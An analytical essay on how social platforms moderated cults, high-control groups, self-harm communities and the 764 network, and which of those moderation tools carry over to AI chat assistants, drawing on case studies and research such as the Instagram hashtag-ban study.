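# What platform moderation of cults, self-harm communities and religious extremists teaches about chatbots

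## Cults, online recruitment and the difference between a platform and an assistant

Cults, self-harm communities and violent religious movements use social platforms to meet people, and the companies that run those platforms have tried to stop them for about fifteen years. They have blocked searches, put warnings in front of results, deleted posts, and closed accounts and whole communities. Researchers have measured some of the effects. Users began to spell blocked words differently, groups moved to other sites, and people looking for help lost the place where they had found it.

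Many people now take the same questions to an assistant, a general-purpose chatbot that runs on a generative language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Assistants share some users with platforms, but whether the platforms' moderation rules would work for assistants depends on what sort of group is recruiting, how it recruits, and which parts of the process each operator can see or change. Researchers have studied platforms far more than assistants in this area, so a good deal of the comparison has to be inference.

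### Three terms and a long quarrel

The word "cult" once simply meant worship, and Catholics still use it neutrally when they speak of the cult of the Virgin Mary, but in popular use it is now pejorative. Since the late 1970s, most sociologists have preferred the neutral term "new religious movement" for recent or minority religions, most of which are not violent. A third term, "high-control group", covers any group that controls much of its members' behaviour, information and relationships and makes leaving difficult. Because this definition concerns conduct rather than belief, a sales organisation can meet it, while a new religion with strange doctrines does not if its members can leave freely.

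The dispute over the word "cult" intensified after 1978, when more than nine hundred members of the Peoples Temple died at Jonestown in Guyana, by murder or coerced suicide. Campaigners and governments then proposed lists of groups to ban or watch. In *Cults and Online Violent Extremism*, Newcombe, Harvey and colleagues (2023) object that nobody has found a consistent way to tell such groups from established religions, which may also have charismatic leaders and be prone to violence. They write for Inform, a British research body that the sociologist Eileen Barker founded to provide reliable information about minority religions. Inform usually avoids the label and reports facts about a group instead. Its *When is a Group a Cult?* gives examples of such facts, such as a founder's murder conviction or a leader who has grown rich while the followers live in poverty.

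Barker's distrust of the label came from her fieldwork. In the 1970s, much of the British press and public believed that the Unification Church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, brainwashed recruits using methods that almost no one could resist. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and lock them up until they gave up the faith. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) describes following more than a thousand people who attended the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years, so fewer than five in every hundred attendees were still members by then. An American study of 104 potential converts from about the same time had similar results.

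This is strong evidence against brainwashing in any literal sense. It is weaker evidence about harm, because counting who joined and who stayed doesn't show what happened to the few who stayed or how leaving affected the others. Barker also found that the church had fewer than 150 members in Britain when the public imagined it had tens of thousands. The church's visibility was a poor guide to its size, and there is little reason to think visibility is a better guide on social media.

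Clinicians and organisations of former members base their views on different people, and they emphasise the techniques used to control members. An article in Psychiatric Times suggests that many mental health professionals are comfortable with the word "cult", perhaps because they are more likely to see the people who were harmed. Steven Hassan, an American counsellor who once belonged to the church that Barker studied, sorts the techniques into control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. Freedom of Mind's *BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* gives the full list. Behaviour control ranges from rules about clothing and diet to kidnapping and murder. Information control includes deception, keeping members away from outside sources and having them report on one another. Thought control includes loaded language and a ban on critical questions. Emotional control includes alternating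 lavish praise with condemnation and making members terrified of leaving. A group need not use every technique, though Hassan's organisation regards a few, such as deception and teaching members to distrust critics, as universal.

*The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* (Hassan, 2020) reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93 for these items. Alpha is a statistic that rises towards 1 as people's answers to a set of questions move together. Hassan's analysis also found a single strong factor, which he named Authoritarian Control. Both results suggest that the items measure one thing, but a high alpha does not show where on the scale a strict monastery ends and an abusive group begins. An earlier instrument, the Group Psychological Abuse Scale, came from a study of 308 former members of 101 groups, according to Psychiatric Times. Asking former members is a sensible way to learn what abuse looks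 like, but it does not reliably show how common abuse is.

The International Cultic Studies Association (ICSA), an American organisation that serves former members, families and professionals, is closer to Barker's position than their heated quarrel suggests. Rosedale and Langone (2015), then its president and executive director, admit that they dislike the word "cult" but keep it because no substitute has held the public's attention. The definition they quote, from a 1985 conference, centres on manipulation. It describes a group that shows excessive devotion to a person, idea or thing and uses unethical techniques of persuasion and control to advance its leaders' goals, to the actual or possible detriment of members, their families or the community. But they treat "cult" as one end of a continuum with a large grey area, and claim only that some groups harm some members sometimes, which is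 compatible with Barker's figures. The editors of ICSA Today (2015) warn that the word itself can shut down thought. Neither camp publishes a list of bad groups, which is what a content moderator would most like to have.

A person's situation and a recruiter's technique both help explain why people join these groups. Newcombe and colleagues attribute a person's interest in an extremist group more to isolation and a lack of attractive alternatives than to any inborn weakness. Legislators in the Australian state of Victoria, who took evidence on such groups for over a year, reached a similar view by focusing on the victims. The Parliament of Victoria's *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (2026) found that recruiters seek out people who have just lost a relative, moved city or started university.

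The same committee advised the state government not to define "cult" in law. It used the term "coercive high-control groups" and offered a test based on conduct, under which members of a safe group know what they are joining, can voice doubt without punishment, and can leave without losing family, money or safety. Hassan (2026), in *Inside Australia's Landmark Cult Inquiry Report*, welcomed the result, but Doherty (2026), in *Anti-Cultism Down Under*, a hostile opinion piece, calls the new category the old cult stereotype by another name. The Australian Christian Lobby (2025) had feared from the start that a wide enough list of "cult-like" behaviours would include those of mainstream churches. Doherty also attacks the committee's questionnaire, which 317 people answered in a state of seven million. He is right that it cannot show how common coercion is, though it is still useful for understanding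 how coercion proceeds.

Defining cults by their conduct is fairer to unpopular religions, but it is hard for moderators to apply because shunning, forced payments and forbidden friendships mostly happen where no platform can observe them. The platform sees an invitation to a Bible study or a video about meditation, and the wording may be identical whoever posts it.

### Three types of online group, and two neighbours

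Newcombe and colleagues sort the online "cultic" activity that can inspire violence into three types, and they expect any one person to mix them.

A religious group in their sense is established offline and has moved onto the internet. Their example is the Order of Nine Angles, a secretive occult movement that began in Britain in the 1970s and blends Satanism with neo-Nazi and pagan elements. It built a large online presence from 2008. Its writings are easy to find, and many people on Tumblr and Instagram borrow its symbols with little interest in its philosophy. The most violent British and American cases seem to involve neo-Nazi militants who were already inclined to violence and were not necessarily linked to the movement's inner circle.

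The second type, the online cultic milieu, is a loose space where people explore ideas that mainstream authorities reject. It includes anti-vaccine circles and QAnon, the American conspiracy movement for which several platforms later wrote special rules. It consists of a shifting set of influencers and temporary communities, with no membership or single leader. Some of the ideas have a basis in fact. People who distrust drug companies, for instance, can point to Purdue Pharma's aggressive marketing of the opioid OxyContin.

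The third type is fandoms. The standard example is the admirers of the two teenagers who killed thirteen people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999. These fans make art, fiction and memes about the killers. Most people in these spaces describe themselves as researchers. Many sympathize with the killers as bullied outsiders without condoning what they did, and a very few set out to copy them.

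Of the three, only the religious group, the Order of Nine Angles, has anything like a set of members that a platform could expel, and even its membership is hard to determine because its cells work independently and often hide their connections.

This comparison includes self-harm communities because platforms have used the same tools against them. Their members post about cutting, starving themselves or wanting to die, usually under shared tags. Like high-control groups, these communities can develop a private vocabulary, attract isolated people and make harm seem ordinary. But their differences from those groups matter more for policy. Many have no leader or doctrine, and nobody profits when a member stays. Members also look after one another. Someone who posts a picture of an injury may get encouragement to go on, or messages from a stranger who stays up with them until morning, and sometimes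 both in one thread. Removing the community also removes this support. There are exceptions, such as the 764 network, whose members coerce children into injuring themselves.

Violent religious movements such as Islamic State look more like the classic high-control group, because they have a doctrine, an organisation and recruiters. But they direct their violence at outsiders, and governments outlaw them by name, so platforms can rely on an official list. A group that isolates its members and takes their savings may have broken no law and appear on no list. Rules made for Islamic State therefore fit most high-control groups poorly, and new religious movements in general even less well.

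### From a public post to a costly commitment

Recruitment seldom happens in a single moment. The Parliament of Victoria committee found that most people who told it their stories had not realised they were being recruited. Their testimony makes it possible to reconstruct in fair detail how people are recruited online.

Recruitment begins in public. A witness whom the committee calls Gloria described recruiters who look for people following a Christian account on Instagram, then write to them, saying they noticed them there by chance. Other recruiters let the recruit write first. One man found well-made YouTube videos about the teachings of Jesus and wrote to thank the people behind them.

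Recruitment then moves to a private channel. A contributor who had watched one such group wrote that viewers somehow receive an invitation to a closed Bible study, and feel special because most YouTube channels never reply. Another attended a class that met from 6:30 to 9:30 on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, a total of nine hours a week. The organisers called it non-denominational and did not disclose who ran it. They told students not to exchange contact details, to put the class before job and university, and not to discuss its contents with friends or family, who they said might be confused. The student therefore had nobody outside the class to discuss it with.

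The larger demands come later still. Ahona Guha, a clinical psychologist, told the committee that free online courses on meditation and astral projection had drawn her into a group. She said its controlling side became clear only around the third or fourth course, by which time people had usually put in about six months. Sarah Steel, another contributor, described courses that start with a cheap introductory offer and then rise in price until followers can no longer pay. They then work off the fees and end up giving the group all their spare time.

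This route is a composite of accounts from different people and probably from different groups, and the committee did not rule on whether any named group was coercive. In the recurring sequence, the group discloses its nature and demands only after the recruit has made some commitment.

People can follow a similar path in a fandom that has no leader and charges no fees. Newcombe and colleagues recount the case of Lindsay Souvannarath, who made an image of the Columbine killers and posted it with the tag #columbine. James Gamble replied. Their conversation moved to private messages and developed into a plan for a massacre in Nova Scotia in 2015, which failed.

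The Parliament of Victoria's *Impact of high-control groups revealed* (2025) reports that 38 per cent of respondents to the committee's questionnaire had come in through a friend or relative, so it would be a mistake to conclude that most recruitment happens online. Judging by Barker's workshops, most people who take a first step probably go no further. Platform moderators can most easily observe the first stage of recruitment, when there is usually nothing to object to. By the time someone tells the recruit to keep quiet, the conversation may have moved to a private call or another company's messaging app.

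### Four people who type the same words

A group's name in a search box can come from at least four kinds of user.

Recruiters are looking for prospects, or for what others are posting about the group. Seekers have received a message, watched a video or read a news story and want to know more. Worried parents and students writing essays are in much the same position. Members may be content, or may have doubts that would be dangerous to voice inside the group. Former members want to understand what happened, find others who left, or warn people off.

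Recruiters and members overlap, since members may have to meet recruitment quotas and may themselves be under coercion. People also move between roles, sometimes within a year. Platform rules usually give too little attention to former members. Newcombe and colleagues know of many cases in which people who had been harmed in a group began to share their stories online, came to see the pattern in the group's behaviour, and built a new community. High-control groups work hard to prevent such conversations. A former member's post will tend to contain the group's name, its jargon and quotations from its leader, so a filter that looks for those words will flag warnings about the group as readily as the group's own recruitment posts.

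### What each operator can do

Platforms have a graded set of measures. In rough order of severity:

1. Counter-messaging shows people material meant to weaken a group's appeal or lead them to help.
2. A content advisory puts a warning or an offer of help before search results, and the user can click past it.
3. Downranking leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people.
4. A search ban blocks the results for a hashtag or search term, though the posts themselves may stay up.
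5. Quarantine, a measure of the discussion site Reddit, hides a community from search and the front page and puts a warning before it.
6. Removal deletes a particular post.
7. Deplatforming removes an account or a whole community from the service.

The grading reflects the idea that a company should intervene more readily when it promotes content itself and when the audience is larger. Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety staff, explains this through four layers, each held to a stricter standard than the one before: what the platform hosts, what it ranks highly, what it recommends to people who did not ask for it, and what it is paid to promote.

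An assistant's operator has a different kit:

- Trained behaviour is what the model tends to answer, or decline to answer, as a result of the examples and feedback that its developers used.
- An input filter checks the user's message, and may block it, before the model replies.
- An output filter checks the reply, sometimes while it is already appearing on the screen.
- A crisis message gives a helpline number or similar help when the conversation suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm.
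- An account ban ends a user's access.

The filters can be as crude as any on a platform. Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, describes how the image generator Midjourney tried to prevent sexual pictures by refusing prompts that contained any of a list of anatomical words, including "cervix". A blog post from Forum AI, a company that sells evaluations of model behaviour, recommends putting most of the effort into training and leaving the output filter to catch rare failures. That is one practitioner's judgement, but it fits the problem of the four users, because a model that considers the whole conversation might be able to tell them apart, while a word filter cannot.

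The two systems differ in ways that bear on nearly every tool:

| | Platform | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the words? | Users; the operator hosts and ranks them | The model, in reply to a prompt |
| Who sees them? | Anyone from a few followers to millions | Usually one person |
| Is there a community to remove? | Yes: a forum, page or group, and its accounts | No; the operator can close individual accounts |
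| Is context visible? | The post, its thread and the poster's history, but seldom why a reader is looking | The conversation so far and any stored memory, including claims by the user that nobody can check |
| What can the operator observe? | Resharing, links between accounts, the growth of a group | Prompts, replies and account activity, with few links between users |

*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares generative AI and social media feature by feature and concludes that, for the purposes of regulation, they differ mostly in degree. Both moderate and personalise content, and both are opaque about how they reach decisions. Forum AI describes a sharper difference. Platform staff can intervene separately in hosting, ranking and recommending, whereas an assistant combines all three in one model that produces one response. Social media moderators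 also learned to catch coordinated campaigns by the speed and pattern of resharing, with little reference to content, because content was so easy to disguise. That method doesn't work for a conversation between one person and one model, because there is no resharing to measure.

Whether a platform moderation tool carries over to chatbots seems to depend on the tool. A helpline number in a chat is recognisably the same device as an offer of help shown before search results. Deplatforming a community has no counterpart when a chatbot has no community to remove. Services where users publish chatbot characters for others to talk to are a partial exception, because the operator can take down a character.

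Appel also points to a difference in when moderation happens and whether users can see it. Platforms usually moderate after publication, and the poster can often see that a post or account has been removed. An assistant's operator mostly moderates before the user receives anything, and the model will usually give some reply, so the user may never learn that a different answer was possible. A recruiter who gets a bland reply therefore has a less obvious restriction to work around than one whose hashtag has just stopped working. Similarly, a former member who asks about the group they left and gets a vague reply has no removal notice to appeal, and the operator may receive no complaint alerting it to the mistake.

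## How platforms decided which groups to act against

Platforms have written three kinds of rules for deciding which groups to remove. Some name the group, some describe a belief or theme, and some describe conduct such as threats, coercion or encouraging people to hurt themselves. Large platforms generally use all three. Even so, several well-documented high-control groups kept recruiting on YouTube and Facebook for years.

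### Names, beliefs and conduct

A list of names is the easiest rule to apply, because somebody else, often a government, has already judged the group. The moderator only has to establish that an account belongs to it, and can remove the account even if its posts are harmless. In June 2023 YouTube removed the channel of Apollo Quiboloy, a Philippine religious leader. By 7 July it had also removed the channels of his church, the broadcaster Sonshine Media Network International and the programme Laban Kasama ang Bayan. YouTube's statement, in The Philippine Star's *YouTube removes other channels affiliated with Quiboloy* (2023), cited US sanctions law and did not mention the content of any video. Platforms can evidently use such lists against churches as well as armed groups, once a government has listed the relevant name.

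Lists miss any group that nobody has judged yet, and they go out of date. In April 2021 police in Colorado found the mummified body of Amy Carlson, leader of the small spiritual group Love Has Won. CBS News' *'Love Has Won' Cult Reappears Online Under New Name* reports that members soon reappeared online as "5D Full Disclosure". A moderator searching for the old name would have had to work out the connection. Lists also repeat the judgement of whoever wrote them, and some states label peaceful minority religions extremist.

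QAnon posed a different problem because it had no members to list. In August 2020 Facebook began removing QAnon pages and groups that discussed potential violence. On 6 October it extended the ban to every page, group and Instagram account that represented QAnon, even if it contained nothing violent. Nine days later YouTube introduced a narrower rule, which prohibited videos that targeted a person or group with the kind of conspiracy theory that people had used to justify real violence. Facebook's moderators therefore had to decide whether an account represented QAnon, while YouTube's had to decide whether a video targeted someone, which is partly a question about conduct.

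A rule based on belief can still apply to a movement that has no leader and changes its accounts every week. But it also covers believers who have threatened nobody, and moderators must be able to tell a supporter from a journalist or a worried relative quoting the same slogans. Some of the people removed under it carry on elsewhere.

High-control groups tend to fall under such rules by accident. Love Has Won, for example, mixed New Age healing, reincarnation and a war against an evil "Cabal" in its doctrine, and later absorbed parts of QAnon. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Love Has Won Timeline*, the group's channel on the messaging app Telegram had roughly 35,000 followers, who posted both kinds of material. A platform enforcing a QAnon ban could have removed the group for its politics without considering how it treated the people living with its leader. The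 ban would not have applied if the group had kept to its New Age teachings.

Rules about conduct fit high-control groups best, but platforms can apply them only to what they see, which is mainly posts. On 29 January 2024 YouTube removed Emmanuel TV, the main channel of the megachurch founded by the Nigerian preacher TB Joshua. The channel had more than half a million followers, according to The Star's *YouTube terminates TB Joshua's official channel* (2024). The BBC had recently reported allegations of sexual abuse and torture against Joshua, who died in 2021. The church has said previous allegations of wrongdoing were unfounded.

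A complaint about videos prompted YouTube to remove the channel of TB Joshua's megachurch. openDemocracy's *YouTube removes official channel of TB Joshua’s megachurch* describes how its journalists found and reported more than 50 videos that amplified abuse, including content aimed at survivors of the church. YouTube cited its hate speech policies, according to The Christian Post's *YouTube removes channel of televangelist cult leader TB Joshua, citing ‘hate speech’*. The company did not have to decide whether the preacher had assaulted anyone, which it was in no position to do. By the same logic, a church whose leader abused his followers would have kept its channel if it had broadcast only hymns.

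Conduct rules are also slow by design. Under YouTube's *Violent extremist or criminal organizations policy*, a first violation normally brings a warning with no penalty, and YouTube may close a channel after three strikes within 90 days. This is fair to someone who has made a mistake, but less suited to a group that spends years posting public videos that almost break the rules while making its serious demands by private message.

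### Below the threshold

Nicola Mathieson of the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, which publishes research for technology companies, wrote the policy section of Newcombe and colleagues' report on cults and violent extremism. She observes that companies acted against QAnon during the pandemic, but that other cultic activity often fell below the threshold for moderation. She asks companies to look again at what such groups do and the harm that might follow. She doesn't say how many groups fell below the threshold or by how much. Three cases suggest why some did.

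Twin Flames Universe is an online spirituality school that a Michigan couple, Jeff and Shaleia, built on YouTube videos and a Facebook group. It promises to unite students with a divinely chosen partner. VICE's *This YouTube School Promised True Love. Students Say They Got Exploited Instead*, from February 2020, draws on interviews with half a dozen former students and three parents of current ones. Lenae Burchell said she spent up to 30 hours a week on coursework and unpaid sales. Unlimited access to the relationship videos cost $2,222. Parents said their children cut off contact unless the family supported the group or sent money. One woman said her coaches urged her to keep approaching a man who had a restraining order against her, and that police arrested her for doing so. The founders denied running a cult or ever pressuring anyone.

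No government had listed the school, so platforms could not identify it from a list of names. A rule about belief would have had to ban talk of twin flames, an idea common on wellness sites. The actress Megan Fox has used the term to describe her own relationship, and Carlson also called her partners twin flames. The conduct that former students described took place largely in paid classes and coaching sessions.

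Some of it was visible, though. One Facebook post from March 2019, signed as coming from Jeff, used an image of rape to berate students who hadn't sold enough courses. A moderator could have read the post as harassment or as a tasteless sales talk to willing adults. Jeff's defence was roughly the second, as he put the post down to his "blunt" style. The group also outwardly followed good practice. After a student's suicide in 2019 came to light, its website and one of its Facebook pages carried a notice encouraging anyone with suicidal thoughts to call a prevention hotline. Another spiritual influencer, Teal Swan, had a similar notice on her site. Such a notice would not break a rule against promoting self-harm.

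By late 2023 the Facebook forum had gained tens of thousands of members, VICE found when it returned to the story. Outside intervention came from the state, more than five years after the first VICE article. In July 2025 investigators searched the leaders' properties after a judge found probable cause, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Announces Twin Flames Universe Investigation* (2025). CP24's *Police descend on Twin Flames Universe headquarters months after W5 expose* (2025) quotes the attorney general, Dana Nessel, as saying the organisation "allegedly uses coercive control over its members". The search does not prove the allegations, and it would be harsh to blame Facebook for failing to establish in 2020 what prosecutors needed a warrant to investigate. Moderation could also easily have done damage. A block on the group's name would also have hidden one former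 member's Reddit post, which had become a meeting place for people who had left and for their families.

Love Has Won left more evidence in public. It posted its first YouTube video in January 2009 and for a time added new ones almost daily. Much of the content was eccentric but harmless, such as early clips that presented clouds over the mountains as starships. But the group also sold colloidal silver, a liquid containing particles of the metal, as a treatment for COVID-19 until the US Food and Drug Administration ordered it to stop. In September 2020 a member said on video that the group's leader, Amy Carlson, had at times asked to go to a hospital, and that members had refused to take her because they feared someone there would attack her. She was dead by April 2021, and the coroner attributed her decline to alcohol abuse, anorexia and doses of colloidal silver.

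A rule against withholding medical care might have caught that video, if anyone had reported it and a moderator had taken it literally. But the person at risk was the leader herself, and few people would have identified a cult's leader as its victim. A narrower rule might have worked better. For a time, YouTube's medical misinformation policy prohibited anyone from promoting colloidal silver to prevent or treat disease, which a moderator could enforce without deciding what counts as a cult. However, a company can drop such a rule whenever it wants. *YouTube now allows promotion of colloidal silver* (Naidu, 2025) reports that YouTube removed the substance from its policy in October 2025.

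The worst case is that of Paul Mackenzie, a Kenyan preacher who told his followers to fast until they met Jesus. More than 400 people died on remote land in the Shakahola forest. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Good News International Ministries Timeline* shows how late the government listed his church. Mackenzie launched a television station and a YouTube channel in 2015. In October 2017 police took 93 children into custody and charged him with promoting radicalisation, but courts repeatedly acquitted him for lack of evidence. He led followers into the forest from 2019. Investigators dug up the first bodies in April 2023, and the government declared his church an organised criminal group nine months later, on 31 January 2024. A platform relying on official lists would have had no reason to act in time to help prevent the deaths.

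His theology was not a clear signal either. According to the same history, most elements of his teaching, including the end of the world, exorcism, fasting and distrust of doctors, appear in many religious groups. Kenya may have 15 to 20 million Pentecostals, and a rule broad enough to cover the themes of his sermons would also have covered many ordinary churches.

That leaves conduct as the basis for a decision. After the arrest, the BBC found hundreds of his sermons online. Its journalists watched dozens of the videos and found no direct order to fast, according to the copy of their report on MyJoyOnline, though he often spoke of followers giving up what they held dear, including their lives. In one sermon he referred to people who say their children are crying from hunger, and added "let them die. Is there a problem there?" Anyone who knows about the graves will hear this as an instruction,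 but a moderator in 2019 might have heard a preacher exaggerating about the duty to spread the gospel. I suspect most moderators would have left the sermon up.

YouTube had less excuse for leaving Paul Mackenzie's channels up after his arrest. The BBC's *Pastor Paul Mackenzie* says that BBC journalists flagged the channels to the company after the arrest, and that the channels were still active when the article was published. Some videos carried advertisements. By then the exhumations were international news, so moderators did not have to infer anything from the sermons. Mackenzie's more direct instructions may never have been public. The Standard's *How Makenzi moved Shakahola tales online after church was closed* describes WhatsApp messages, presented to a children's court, in which followers appeared to obey his directives however dangerous they were. He and his followers denied the charges.

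The Kenyan courts have now ruled on both his conduct and his teaching. In November 2026 a judge sentenced him to 200 years for the murder of 190 children and one adult, and on 25 November a magistrate convicted him of assault and cruelty to children. *Kenya cult leader found guilty of new assault and cruelty charges* (Musambi, 2026) reports that the magistrate separated the parents' responsibility from their religious beliefs and said that religion did not excuse cruelty. A day later, according to allAfrica (2026), another court convicted him of radicalisation and of facilitating a terrorist act, over teachings that encouraged people to fast to death. The courts had witnesses, autopsies and several years, so someone reviewing a sermon in a queue of reported videos should not be expected to make the same finding.

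### 764 and the argument over naming

Nearly everything the network 764 does already breaks platform rules. It emerged in 2021 from the Com, a loose collection of online communities that engage in hacking, extortion and violence. Members of 764 coerce children into producing sexual images and injuring themselves. Police in 28 countries arrested more than 200 people linked to the network between 2020 and 2025.

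Those figures come from *Beyond Extremism* (February 2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that monitors extremism. Its analysts listed the harms associated with 764 and similar communities, then checked whether the published rules of ten services covered each one as of November 2025. All ten prohibited child sexual abuse material. Eight had an explicit rule on self-harm, and six on sextortion, the use of sexual images for blackmail. Only Instagram clearly covered swatting, which means making a false emergency call to send armed police to someone's home. *Beyond Extremism* concludes that platforms already prohibit most of the harm and that the main difficulty is enforcement.

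The study describes enforcement against the network as fragmented and reactive. Child safety, cybercrime and violence often fall to different teams, while the network moves easily between all three. Members look for victims on large platforms and in games, then take them to private chats on Discord or Telegram. Some keep dozens or hundreds of spare accounts. Groups set up backup channels in advance, and some post chat rules prohibiting the material they exist to share. This description is detailed and fits the arrests, but it rests on the analysts' monitoring. The study gives no figures for how often platforms removed accounts or how quickly the accounts came back, and the ten-service comparison covers only what companies have written down.

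The analysts want platforms to move from rules about groups to rules about behaviour. They argue that 764 is only the latest form of a changing subculture and has no ideology to identify it by. Existing rules can miss such people. Tumblr's rule on mass violence, as the study reads it, applied only when the target was a protected group, so it might not cover praise for killing at random. Instagram's rule on sharing terrorist manuals depended on a link to a dangerous organisation. Both rules would be stronger if they described the act instead.

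Behaviour is harder to define in the case of the True Crime Community, a fandom that celebrates mass killers. The study's analysts link it to at least 15 school attacks or disputed plots since January 2024, but say its members rarely, if ever, encourage violence directly. They recommend that moderators look at shared imagery and style as well as explicit statements. But a rule about visual style is much closer to a rule about belief than to a rule about threats. The analysts say that even fans who label their profiles "Does Not Condone" help to sustain the fandom. Newcombe and colleagues, who distinguish sympathy for the Columbine killers from approval, suggest that an interest in tactics is a better sign of danger. Their approach would spare more harmless people, but someone would have to follow an individual closely enough to notice that interest developing.

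Judging 764 by conduct alone is also a problem because many participants are victims as well as perpetrators. A child who posts a picture of a fresh injury has broken the rule on self-harm, perhaps because an adult threatened to send photographs to her parents. Removing her account enforces the rule but may also destroy evidence or cut her off from people who could help. The study therefore recommends providing links to support services alongside removals.

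Governments have meanwhile continued to name groups. Canada listed 764 as a terrorist entity in December 2025 (Nocte, 2026, *Distinctive Hallmarks*). Platforms have good practical reasons to welcome such listings. Once a group is listed, a moderator who has tied an account to it can act without waiting for the next offence. The listing gives the company a public legal basis for the removal and narrows any appeal to whether the account belonged to the group. Companies can also share the names of listed groups, so a small gaming service with no specialist staff can search for those names and the associated symbols on the day it receives the list.

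Nocte favours constantly updated keyword lists for similar reasons, while acknowledging that these communities use numbers and spelling variants in their names. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue argues that keywords will not reliably catch images and implied meanings. Both points seem right to me, but for different groups. Members of 764 want notoriety, so they have to display the brand somewhere. Love Has Won had good reason to drop its name after the police found Carlson's body. A network whose members want a reputation has less reason to do so, although a terrorist listing could itself become something to boast about.

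Legal listings also differ between countries. According to Nocte, five countries have listed the Terrorgram Collective, a neo-fascist propaganda network, and three have listed the Maniac Murder Cult, but only New Zealand has listed the Order of Nine Angles. A global platform has to decide which country's list to follow, and its choice affects what users may post.

The dispute is smaller than it sounds, because the institute itself recommends coordinated removals across platforms, modelled on police action against Islamic State and Terrorgram. It also suggests building on a database in which companies share digital fingerprints of known material. Companies must agree on whom to remove before they can coordinate a removal. A sensible arrangement would list networks based on their conduct, use the list to help companies act together, and set a deadline for reviewing each entry. That would probably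 work tolerably well for 764.

It would do little about Twin Flames Universe. The institute's catalogue of harms covers sexual offences, cybercrime and physical violence, all of which involve psychological damage. It has no entry for cutting someone off from their family, taking over their working hours or making them afraid to leave. Rules against financial scams or harassment may cover some of this. The institute found that existing rules cover most harms, but that finding is about a violent network and isn't a reason to think the rules are adequate for high-control groups in general.

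### What each rule would mean for an assistant

An assistant has no group pages to remove, so a group's name appears mostly in people's questions. If an operator used a platform's list as an input filter, the filter would mainly block questions about the groups on it, including those from worried relatives and former members. The list would be more useful as background knowledge. A model that recognises a group's name can provide information about who runs it and what courts have found. It would also need information about name changes, since someone invited to a "5D Full Disclosure" session would benefit from hearing about Love Has Won.

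Rules about belief may suit assistants better than they suit platforms. When Facebook removed a QAnon page, it silenced the people who had written it. An operator that stops its assistant from asserting that a satanic cabal runs the world is restricting only what its own product says, and users remain free to disagree. The assistant should still give a student an accurate account of what QAnon's followers believe, and it should not respond to a Pentecostal's question about the end times with a warning about cults.

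The two settings differ most on conduct. Platforms seldom see a recruiter planning how to isolate someone, but a recruiter may ask an assistant to help with the plan. A coach might ask for a message that will persuade a student to stop speaking to her mother, or for a way to approach a man who has taken out a restraining order. The purpose is clear from these requests, but recruiters can leave it out. A request for a confidentiality policy for a Bible class is ordinary, and it could produce the same instruction to keep quiet that the witnesses in Victoria described. A conduct rule for assistants also has to cover the model's replies, since they can encourage self-harm or discourage a lonely user from trusting their family.

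The developers' written policies focus more on conduct than on named groups. At the end of 2025, the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibited using their models to promote or facilitate self-harm, terrorism or violent extremism, and none came with a public list of forbidden groups. Someone still has to decide which movements count as violent extremism, so the developers may keep some kind of unpublished list. The policies cover coercive control less clearly. A ban on harassment would cover the coach writing to a man with a restraining order, but it is less clear which prohibition would cover a timetable that leaves recruits no free evenings, or a script for asking them to hand over their savings.

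A written policy doesn't guarantee how a model will answer. To find out, a tester could ask an assistant the same question about a group while posing as a curious stranger, a parent, a current member and a former member. The groups should include one that governments have listed, one they haven't and one that has changed its name. If the answers grew vaguer whenever a listed name appeared, no matter who asked, the assistant would in practice be applying a rule by name, whatever its developer had published. If it answered frankly about 764 but described Twin Flames Universe only in the group's own words, it would have the same gap as the platforms.

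Companion services that host user-made characters face part of the problem that platforms first faced. If a character imitates Mackenzie and urges people to fast, an operator could find it by name and might reasonably remove it. The operator would have to examine conversations to find a nameless spiritual guide that gradually asks for secrecy and obedience.

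## Hashtag bans and the coded language that followed

After a platform decides what content to act against, it has to find it, and the easiest way is to search for particular words. In the spring of 2012, Instagram stopped returning search results for some hashtags linked to eating disorders, and users began to misspell them. There is clear evidence that users evaded the ban but much weaker evidence that it left anyone worse off, though people often cite the episode as proof that banning words backfires.

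### What Instagram changed

In February 2012, a Huffington Post writer published a widely read article about Tumblr blogs that collected pictures of very thin people to encourage weight loss. Under pressure from the press, Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr had all announced measures by May against "pro-eating-disorder" content, which presents illnesses such as anorexia as a way of life. *Beyond the hashtag* (Gerrard, 2018) describes these measures and explains why the platforms targeted hashtags.

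A hashtag is a word or phrase, marked with a # sign, that a user adds to a post. Anyone who searches for the tag can find the post, including people who have never heard of its author. Under Instagram's search ban, users could still publish photographs with a banned tag, but a search for it returned nothing. Other tags got only a content advisory, which warned of graphic content and linked to sources of help.

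Hashtags appealed to the companies because users had already sorted their own posts by tagging them. Without a tag, somebody has to decide whether a picture of a slim woman promotes fitness or starvation, and the same picture can circulate as both. Human moderators had a few seconds for each post, and software at the time was no better at judging them. In 2015 the photo site Flickr launched an automatic tagging system that labelled pictures of the Dachau concentration camp "jungle gym".

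Instagram never published a full list of the tags it restricted, and the list changed from day to day. When Gerrard tested the app some years later, searching for a restricted tag could return nothing, only 36 "top posts", a help message that the user could get past, or an error message that gave the number of posts with the tag but showed none of them.

### Seventeen tags and 672 variants

In their 2016 paper, *#thyghgapp*, Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech studied what users did next. They collected 2.5 million pro-eating-disorder posts from 2011 to 2014, a period that began before the ban. Starting from 17 tags that Instagram had either banned or put behind an advisory, they found 672 lexical variants, an average of almost 40 per tag. Lexical variants are altered spellings that keep a term's meaning, like the one in the paper's title.

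Use of the banned terms fell after 2012, according to Georgia Tech's press release *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help*, and Chancellor said that people "pretty much stopped using" them. But posts under the variants drew about 15 per cent more comments and 30 per cent more likes than posts under the original tags. They also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often. Munmun De Choudhury, another of the researchers, suggested that the ban could have contributed by giving people more to look at. Before the ban, she said, a search found only the word someone had in mind, but afterwards it brought up dozens of similar tags that Instagram had not restricted.

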